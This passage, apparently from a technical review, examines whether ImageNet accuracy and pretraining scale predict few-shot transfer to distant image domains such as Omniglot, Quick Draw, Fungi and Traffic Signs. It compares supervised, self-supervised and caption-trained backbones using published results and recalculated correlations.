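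The effect of more pretraining data varied by domain. For ResNet-101x3, switching from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k added 10.0 points on Fungi, while switching to the much larger JFT added only 1.9. On Quick Draw, JFT helped more, adding 6.2 points compared with 4.1 for ImageNet-21k. Both datasets seemed to help on Omniglot. On Traffic Signs, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with ImageNet-21k and 7.1 with JFT. The JFT drop is about equal to its margin of error, but it is probably real because ResNet-50 also lost 7.3 points when JFT replaced ImageNet.

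Large networks and large datasets also seem to work best together. With ImageNet pretraining, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101x3 raised the average score by 1.8 points. With JFT pretraining, the same change raised the average by 5.3 points and the Omniglot and Quick Draw scores by about 7 points each. ResNet-50 gained little on average from JFT and did slightly worse on Quick Draw. A network may need to be large to learn from so many varied images without losing features that suit drawings. If so, the lack of improvement with size under ImageNet pretraining alone understates what larger networks can do in these domains.

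### Smaller networks that do better

Three smaller systems in the same study beat BiT's largest network on at least one distant domain.

| Method | Backbone | Training data | Omniglot | Quick Draw | Fungi | Traffic Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | ResNet-101x3 | JFT | 76.5 | 71.3 | 62.6 | 69.1 |
| CrossTransformers | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 84.6 | 73.3 | 48.0 | 80.1 |
| SUR | seven ResNet-18s | seven Meta-Dataset sources | 92.8 | 81.7 | 63.7 | 50.0 |
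| MD-Transfer | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 80.9 | 61.1 | 35.4 | 85.3 |

Doersch and colleagues designed CrossTransformers to counter supervision collapse. The method learns from practice few-shot tasks, half of which require the network to match altered copies of the same image instead of recognizing a class. Although it was trained only on ImageNet photographs, it clearly beat the JFT-trained network on Omniglot and Traffic Signs. It trailed by 14.6 points on Fungi, however, so it was not a better method in general.

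SUR trains a separate backbone on each of seven sources, including Omniglot, Quick Draw and Fungi, and learns to weight their features for each new task. It was tested on new classes, but it had trained on other characters and sketches. With small networks and images only 84 pixels wide, it did far better than BiT on Omniglot and Quick Draw. On Traffic Signs, for which it had no related training data, its accuracy was only 50.0%. When Dumoulin and colleagues gave SUR larger networks and higher-resolution images, its Meta-Dataset average rose by less than a point, and it did no better on Omniglot or Quick Draw.

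MD-Transfer's result is the most surprising of the three because the method involves no special few-shot training. It is the fine-tuning baseline from the original Meta-Dataset study and uses a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet at low resolution. On Traffic Signs, it beat every BiT model in the earlier table by at least 9 points. BiT's ResNet-18, also pretrained on ImageNet and tested at the same low resolution, scored 69.5%.

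MD-Transfer fine-tuned with a cosine classifier and settings chosen on validation tasks, while BiT applied one standard recipe to every Meta-Dataset task. Replacing MD-Transfer's cosine classifier with an ordinary linear one lowered its Traffic Signs score by 10 points. How a network adapts can therefore matter more on this dataset than 230 times as much pretraining data, and some of BiT's apparent limit on Traffic Signs may come from its fine-tuning recipe.

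These tasks also gave fine-tuning many more support images than the 25 in a 5-way 5-shot task. Luo and colleagues report that Meta-Dataset support sets average 421 images for Traffic Signs and 89 for Omniglot. MD-Transfer's success on Traffic Signs may therefore not carry over to tasks with 25 images.

### Results from 2026

FewTrans, a 2026 benchmark by Luo and colleagues, includes a 101-layer BiT network pretrained on ImageNet-21k and CLIP's image encoder, which was pretrained on 400 million captioned images. The table compares their accuracy after full fine-tuning with that of two supervised networks pretrained on standard ImageNet.

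| Backbone | Pretraining data | Fungi | Plant Disease | Flowers | Quick Draw | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 47.6 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 64.8 | 63.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 60.8 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | ImageNet-21k | 67.9 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 68.2 |
| CLIP image encoder | captioned images | 58.9 | 83.7 | 95.9 | 78.9 | 73.1 |

BiT beats ConvNeXt-B by about 7 to 9 points on mushrooms, diseased leaves and flowers but trails it on both collections of drawings. Since BiT has an older architecture, its lead on plants and fungi probably comes from the additional pretraining data. BiT still beats the plain ResNet-50 on drawings, so its architecture could explain why it trails ConvNeXt-B there.

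CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as ConvNeXt-B, but it does no better on Fungi or Plant Disease. It leads by 3.8 points on Quick Draw and by 15.0 points on Aircraft (70.7% against 55.7%).

Luo and colleagues conclude that the size of the pretraining dataset matters, and on average it does. BiT scores 79.5% over all ten datasets, against 77.9% for ConvNeXt-B. But the amount of data doesn't explain why CLIP lags so far behind BiT on mushrooms despite being pretrained on nearly 30 times as many images.

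Luo and colleagues did not include larger architectures in their comparison of pretrained models, so the benchmark does not show how the largest supervised networks perform. FewTrans also requires every class to have an ordinary name that CLIP's text encoder can process, which probably explains why Omniglot is absent. For characters and road signs, the 2021 scores are still the most direct evidence on scale.

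### Missing classes or specialised features?

Pretraining on large datasets could transfer poorly to distant domains because the datasets contain few relevant classes. In that case, a larger dataset would help if it added relevant images. Alternatively, training on more natural objects could specialize the features for those objects and make them less suitable for signs or characters, so more data of the same kind could hurt transfer.

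Dumoulin and colleagues tested the first explanation by removing all classes related to aircraft, birds and fungi from JFT, about 3% of the data. When a ResNet-50 was pretrained on the rest, its accuracy fell from 87.1% to 73.1% on Aircraft and from 92.5% to 79.2% on Birds. Removing only the images that also appeared in the test datasets made almost no difference, so the original accuracy did not come simply from memorizing test images.

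The same ResNet-50 scored 90.8% on Birds with ordinary ImageNet pretraining. Pretraining on nearly 300 million images without bird classes therefore worked less well for recognizing birds than pretraining on 1.3 million images that included some bird classes.

On Fungi, the removal lowered the score by only 1.1 points, perhaps because JFT had little useful material on mushrooms. That would also explain why JFT helped so much less than ImageNet-21k on this dataset. In Stevens, a ViT trained on pictures of living things beat the more general SigLIP 2 on fungi, which fits the same pattern.

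Error on Omniglot and ISIC rose as ResNet-18 was trained on more of ImageNet. Missing classes don't explain this, because error should have levelled off if the extra classes were merely irrelevant. The rise was strongest in supervised networks, and on ISIC it did not occur with MoCo-v2, which trains without labels. This suggests that learning to separate ImageNet's classes removed features needed for skin lesions. Abnar and colleagues' results on tissue images support this explanation, since features from the middle of the network worked better than those from the end.

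If specialised features are the problem, adapting the network should recover some of the lost accuracy. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the features of support images from different aircraft types overlapped in a frozen ResNet-50, but formed clear clusters after the researchers trained small modules inside the network. MD-Transfer's 85.3% on Traffic Signs is stronger evidence, because it shows that an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 can learn to classify road signs well without any related pretraining data, given enough support images.

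Each explanation probably matters more in some domains than in others. For Fungi, the main problem seems to be missing classes, and a pretraining set with more plants and mushrooms largely fixes it. For Omniglot and Quick Draw, both explanations have some support. Larger networks with more pretraining data did better, but small networks trained on characters and sketches were still well ahead. Traffic Signs best fits the specialised-features explanation, because more pretraining data lowered accuracy while a different fine-tuning method raised it.

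## Does the link hold for self-supervised models?

The weak and negative correlations described so far come from backbones trained with ImageNet's labels. If the labels make a backbone's features too specialised, backbones trained on the same photographs without labels should avoid the problem, and their few-shot transfer should improve with ImageNet accuracy. Luo and colleagues report that it does, and their scores show this pattern over a wide range of accuracies, but not among the best self-supervised models.

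### How a backbone learns without labels

In self-supervised pretraining, the network solves a "pretext task" whose answers come from the images themselves, as *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) explains.

Contrastive methods such as MoCo make two altered copies of each image, usually by cropping it and distorting its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and to give different images dissimilar ones. If $z_i$ is the feature vector of one copy and $z_{i'}$ that of its partner, a typical loss is

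$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_{i'})/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature and the sum covers the partner and all the other images in the comparison. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 with the partner and 0.2 with each of three other images, and the temperature is 0.2. The network then gives the partner a probability of 87%. This is the softmax loss of ordinary classification, except that every image is its own class. The network therefore gains nothing by ignoring the differences between two mushrooms that happen to share a label.

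Self-distillation methods such as BYOL and DINO use two versions of one network, a student and a teacher. The student receives one altered copy of an image and learns to predict the teacher's output for another. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Two later methods, iBOT and EsViT, also match outputs for parts of the image.

Masked-image methods hide much of each image and train the network to predict the hidden parts. The best known, the masked autoencoder (MAE), predicts the missing pixels. A fourth group, which includes SwAV, clusters similar images and uses the clusters as temporary labels.

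None of these networks has a final layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so researchers need another way to measure ImageNet accuracy. They can freeze the backbone and train a linear classifier on its features, or use a nearest-neighbour vote, in which each validation image takes the most common label among the training images with the most similar features. Both methods use ImageNet's labels, but only after the backbone is trained.

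A self-supervised model's ImageNet accuracy can differ a lot depending on whether it is measured with nearest neighbours or a linear classifier. BYOL's ResNet-50 gets 62.2% with nearest neighbours in Luo and colleagues' study and 74.3% with a linear classifier. SwAV's ResNet-50 gets 62.1% and 75.3%, respectively.

### A strong correlation over a wide range

Luo and colleagues tested 32 self-supervised models pretrained on ImageNet, using the same nine datasets and nearest-centroid classifier as for the supervised models. They measured ImageNet accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier and found that it had a clear positive correlation with few-shot accuracy.

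The best few-shot model is DINO ViT-S/8, a small vision transformer with 8×8-pixel patches. It scores 76.94% on ImageNet and averages 83.33% on few-shot tasks, 1.8 points more than the best supervised model. It also beats every supervised model on Omniglot (96.6%) and Fungi (80.1%), but not on Traffic Signs (80.5%) or Quick Draw (73.5%).

The correlations below are new calculations from the published percentages. The columns leave out progressively more of the models with low ImageNet accuracy.

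| Few-shot dataset | All 32 models | Without the 3 MAE models | 23 models above 60% | 12 models above 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 | −0.36 |
| MSCOCO | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Fungi | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Traffic Signs | 0.82 | 0.65 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Quick Draw | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.63 | −0.29 |
| Omniglot | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Very weak models account for part of the 0.94 correlation. MAE ViT-B scores 20.66% on ImageNet and averages 46.77% on few-shot tasks, far below every model trained with another method. But the correlation is still 0.75 among the 23 models that score above 60% on ImageNet. These models span 16 points of ImageNet accuracy, and the link is stronger among them than among the supervised models, which had a correlation of only 0.19 over a similar range.

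The link also holds when the architecture stays the same. Twelve of the models are standard ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained, and among them the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and few-shot transfer is 0.85.

Traffic Signs is an exception. Its correlation of 0.82 depends on the weakest models and disappears among those above 60%. The best model on this dataset, supervised or not, is a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo-v3, which scores 83.4% here but only 66.6% on ImageNet.

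ImageNet accuracy seems to greatly underestimate how well MAE models classify characters and sketches. MAE ViT-L scores only 42.6% on ImageNet, yet it beats DINO ViT-S/8 on Quick Draw by 2.4 points. MAE ViT-B gets 93.5% on Omniglot but 30.7% on Fungi, where guessing would give 20%. Predicting missing pixels may teach a network a lot about lines and shapes without giving photographs of the same species the similar features that a centroid classifier needs.

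### The best models show a decline

Among the 12 models with ImageNet accuracy above 72%, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average few-shot accuracy is −0.36. With so few models, the margin of error runs from about −0.78 to 0.27, so the correlation alone doesn't establish a decline. Comparisons within model families are more informative. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a smaller to a larger network or, in the last row, from larger to smaller patches.

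| Change | ImageNet | Average | Fungi | Traffic Signs | Quick Draw | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EsViT, Swin-T → Swin-B | +3.0 | −3.5 | −4.6 | +1.0 | −2.9 | −0.7 |
| iBOT, ViT-S → ViT-L | +3.3 | −2.7 | −5.3 | −4.9 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| DINO, ViT-S/16 → ViT-B/16 | +1.7 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-S → ViT-B | +3.9 | +1.7 | +3.0 | +3.5 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| DINO, ViT-S/16 → ViT-S/8 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +5.7 | +0.5 | +1.6 |

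In both EsViT and iBOT, larger models have higher ImageNet accuracy but a lower few-shot average. For EsViT, ImageNet accuracy rises from 74.32% (Swin-T) to 76.19% (Swin-S) and 77.33% (Swin-B), while the few-shot average falls from 81.31% to 79.43% and 77.77%. For iBOT, ImageNet accuracy rises from 73.12% (ViT-S) to 75.28% (ViT-B) and 76.37% (ViT-L), while the few-shot average falls from 81.25% to 80.16% and 78.59%.

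EsViT Swin-B has the highest ImageNet accuracy of all 32 models. BYOL's ResNet-50 scores 15 points lower on ImageNet but has practically the same few-shot average.

Aircraft and Birds account for about three quarters of the net decline in both families. From the smallest EsViT to the largest, accuracy falls by 13.0 points on Aircraft and 10.9 on Birds, but rises by 2.5 points on MSCOCO's everyday objects. The supervised models showed a similar pattern, with ImageNet gains carrying over to familiar objects but not to finer distinctions.

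Self-supervised networks see no labels during pretraining, so labels can't be the only reason higher ImageNet accuracy stops improving few-shot transfer. Larger networks may specialise in ImageNet's photographs even without labels. Researchers also tend to choose self-supervised methods and settings by their ImageNet scores, which could favour features that suit the dataset's 1,000 classes.

The contrast between supervised and self-supervised models is less sharp than Luo and colleagues suggest, because supervised models also had a positive correlation at lower accuracies and a negative one above about 77%. The two turning points are not directly comparable, since nearest-neighbour classification usually gives a lower ImageNet score than a trained classifier.

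### Does nearest-neighbour scoring inflate the link?

The nearest-neighbour vote and the nearest-centroid classifier both compare distances between frozen features without learning which features matter. A backbone whose distances reflect irrelevant details will do badly on both, even if a trained classifier could find useful information in its features. This shared weakness could make ImageNet accuracy look like a better predictor of few-shot transfer than it is.

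Five ResNet-50 methods in Luo and colleagues' study also have published linear scores: InstDisc, MoCo-v1, MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV. Across these five, average few-shot accuracy correlates at 0.90 with the nearest-neighbour score and 0.92 with the linear score. The two scoring methods therefore give nearly the same result, but five models is a very small sample and the two sets of scores may not come from identical weights.

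The choice of ImageNet accuracy measure probably matters more for MAE, because its models are much more accurate after fine-tuning than their nearest-neighbour scores imply. Ranking them by fine-tuned accuracy would move them near the top on ImageNet, but their centroid scores would still be at the bottom, which would weaken the overall correlation. The figure of 0.94 therefore applies to backbones that people intend to use frozen.

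### Thirteen methods on one architecture

The earlier *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) provides another check on the link because it measured ImageNet accuracy with linear classifiers. It compared 13 self-supervised methods and one supervised baseline. All 14 networks were ResNet-50s trained on the same ImageNet images, so neither architecture nor training images could explain the differences between them.

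The few-shot tests used a nearest-centroid classifier and 600 tasks per dataset, mostly with five classes and 20 images per class. Ten datasets came from the 2018 study by Kornblith and colleagues. The other four covered diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions (ISIC) and chest X-rays, which look progressively less like ImageNet.

The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.83 for the average over the first ten datasets and 0.61 for the other four, as Ericsson and colleagues show. With 14 networks, the margins of error are wide enough for these two figures to overlap. The individual datasets vary more:

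| Dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Food | 0.88 |
| Pets | 0.83 |
| Cars | 0.77 |
| Textures | 0.74 |
| Aircraft | 0.42 |
| Crop diseases | 0.69 |
| Satellite images | 0.66 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.52 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.05 |

On skin lesion images (ISIC), higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict better transfer. MoCo-v1 had the second-lowest ImageNet accuracy (60.6%) but the highest ISIC score (53.8%). SwAV was the best self-supervised method on ImageNet (75.3%) but scored only 47.1% on ISIC. Ericsson and colleagues suggest that skin lesion images differ because their texture is unstructured, whereas X-rays are grey but still have a recognisable structure.

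The published coefficients appear to include the supervised network, which has the highest ImageNet accuracy and does very well on the first ten datasets. Without that network, the correlation for those ten, calculated from raw percentages, is 0.79. On Aircraft, the correlation falls from 0.39 to 0.22. The link among self-supervised methods is still strong on average, but weak on Aircraft.

### Why labels helped on familiar subjects

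The supervised ResNet-50 beat all 13 self-supervised methods on eight of the first ten datasets. On cars it scored 82.7%, while the best self-supervised method, BYOL, scored 71.0%. On aircraft it scored 68.9%, and BYOL scored 62.7%. But several self-supervised methods beat the supervised network on the four more distant datasets.

Some of the supervised model's advantage comes from familiar classes. ImageNet includes many pet breeds and vehicle types, so the tight grouping from supervised training helps on tasks with similar classes. Scores on Birds fit this explanation: in Luo and colleagues' study, the supervised ResNet-50 gets 92.0%, compared with 77.5% for DINO and 70.3% for MoCo-v2 with the same architecture. On Textures, where ImageNet's labels are less relevant, both self-supervised versions score higher than the supervised one.

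When Ericsson and colleagues instead trained logistic regression on all the available images, the best self-supervised method beat the supervised network by 10.9 points on aircraft and 13.7 on cars. Having fewer images per class doesn't seem to explain the reversal, since on aircraft the supervised network's lead over BYOL with the centroid classifier grew from 4.5 points with five images per class to 6.3 with 50.

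The more likely causes are the classifier and the number of classes. With enough labelled images, logistic regression can learn to ignore background and lighting, while a centroid classifier depends on pretraining to make the relevant features prominent. The full datasets also require the classifier to distinguish all the classes at once, whereas each few-shot task has only five.

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small test. DINOv2, a newer self-supervised backbone, distinguished cats from dogs with 76.2% accuracy given one image of each and 97.3% given 16. One image of each isn't enough to determine whether the classes differ by species, pose or background. For backbones that process both images and text, Herzog and Wang also propose keeping only the feature directions that vary most between the names of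 ImageNet's classes. This removes much of the irrelevant detail, as supervised training does, and should work better for ordinary objects than for unfamiliar symbols.

Colour is a less convincing explanation. When Ericsson and colleagues reconstructed images from the features, they recovered colours more accurately from the supervised network. They suspect that self-supervised networks learn to ignore colour because their training distorts it, and this could make mushrooms harder to classify. But DINO also distorts colours during training, and its ViT-S/8 has the highest Fungi score of any model that Luo and colleagues tested.

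### Is training without labels better overall?

Luo and colleagues conclude from DINO's lead that self-supervised methods generalise better, but the leading DINO model also has unusually small patches. With 16-pixel patches, the same small DINO transformer averages 81.52%, compared with 81.53% for the best supervised model.

A fairer test keeps the architecture fixed. In the study's separate comparison of training and adaptation methods, Luo and colleagues report these average accuracies on the same nine datasets, in percent:

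| Backbone | Pretraining | Centroid, 5-shot | Fine-tuning, 5-shot | Centroid, 1-shot | Fine-tuning, 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 79.0 | 84.9 | 62.9 | 65.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 78.3 | 83.2 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 55.4 | 60.0 |
| ViT-B | supervised | 80.7 | 88.5 | 67.6 | 72.1 |
| ViT-B | DINO | 81.2 | 88.0 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 83.0 | 90.3 | 68.7 | 75.0 |

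DINO beats supervised training only on 5-shot tasks with ViT-B and a centroid classifier, where it leads by 0.6 points. On 1-shot tasks, supervised training is better in every comparison, by up to 4.3 points. These averages cover both familiar and distant subjects, so training on labels could still lower accuracy in particular domains. CLIP beats both in every comparison, but it learned from far more images, so its lead does not show that captions are better than labels.

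When pretrained on small subsets of ImageNet, MoCo-v2 did about as well as supervised training, but supervised training pulled ahead as the subsets grew, especially on Aircraft, Birds, Fungi and VGG Flower. Luo and colleagues suggest that training a network to distinguish all of ImageNet's classes at once forces it to learn fine details, while self-supervised methods focus more on the image as a whole. They also found that MoCo-v2 benefited equally from more classes and from more images per class, as expected for a method that doesn't use class labels.

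Classifying ImageNet images is a new task for a self-supervised backbone, so its ImageNet score is already a test of transfer, whereas a supervised backbone's score measures success at the task it was trained on. This may be why ImageNet scores predict other transfer results better for self-supervised backbones.

ImageNet scores are also hard to compare between supervised and self-supervised models. The supervised network in Ericsson and colleagues' study had the highest ImageNet accuracy, but with logistic regression on 11 full datasets, it averaged 5.2 points less than DeepCluster-v2. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2024) reports that the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer drops significantly when a comparison includes both kinds of model.

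### DINOv2, DINOv3 and models trained on captions

Most newer backbones are trained on more than ImageNet's 1.3 million images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn without labels from much larger collections, and CLIP and SigLIP learn from captioned images. The ranking of these backbones varies across recent few-shot results.

In the test with cats and dogs, Herzog and Wang found that a base-size CLIP model beat both DINOv2 and a larger DINOv3 model. With one image per class, CLIP scored 84.2%, DINOv3 80.2% and DINOv2 76.2%. With 16, the scores were 99.7%, 97.8% and 97.3%. Yet both DINO models are more accurate than this CLIP model on ImageNet with a linear classifier, so choosing the backbone by ImageNet accuracy would have led to worse results on this test. The test has only two classes, both represented in ImageNet, so it provides limited evidence about distant domains.

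*Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compared how well several backbones find defects in manufactured products, using one example image per product. DINOv3 was the best overall, DINOv2 was competitive, and CLIP was far behind. This order agrees better with ImageNet accuracy, but finding defects is a different problem from sorting images into new classes. CLIP may have done poorly because captions rarely describe details as small as a scratch.

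DINO's advantage also depends on the subject when the classifier is more elaborate than nearest centroids. Xu and colleagues tested their multi-instance classifier with a frozen DINO ViT-S/8 on few-shot tasks from Meta-Dataset and compared it with published results for TSA on a supervised ResNet-34. DINO led by 14.2 points on Fungi (65.6% against 51.4%) but trailed by 4.0 on Omniglot (78.6% against 82.6%), and the two were nearly tied on Quick Draw. The methods differ too much to isolate the backbone's effect, but the results suggest that DINO's strength on natural photographs does not guarantee an advantage on characters.

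Results with more training images show similar limits. According to *DINOv3* (2025), the largest DINOv3 model averages 93.0% with linear classifiers on 12 small datasets, compared with 92.6% for the largest DINOv2. DINOv3 scores 2.2 points higher on scenes but 0.3 lower on aircraft. Most of these scores are already so high that better features could raise them only slightly.

On medical images, newer versions of DINO are not reliably better. *DINO-MX* (2025) found no consistent winner between the original DINO and DINOv2 on blood cells, skin lesions, organ scans and tissue slides, even though DINOv2 is more accurate on ImageNet. *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability* (2025) reports that DINOv3 failed badly at distinguishing similar views of the fetal brain in ultrasound scans. After further pretraining on ultrasound images, it did well even with frozen features.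 Neither study was few-shot, but a few labelled images would be even less able to make up for features the backbone lacks.

Stevens's comparison on ecology images is still the broadest recent evidence. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy there was positive, but weaker among the most accurate checkpoints. ImageNet accuracy can therefore help rule out weak backbones, but it doesn't reliably rank the leading ones. There is too little few-shot evidence on DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP for road signs and handwritten characters to say whether ImageNet accuracy predicts how these models rank on them at all.
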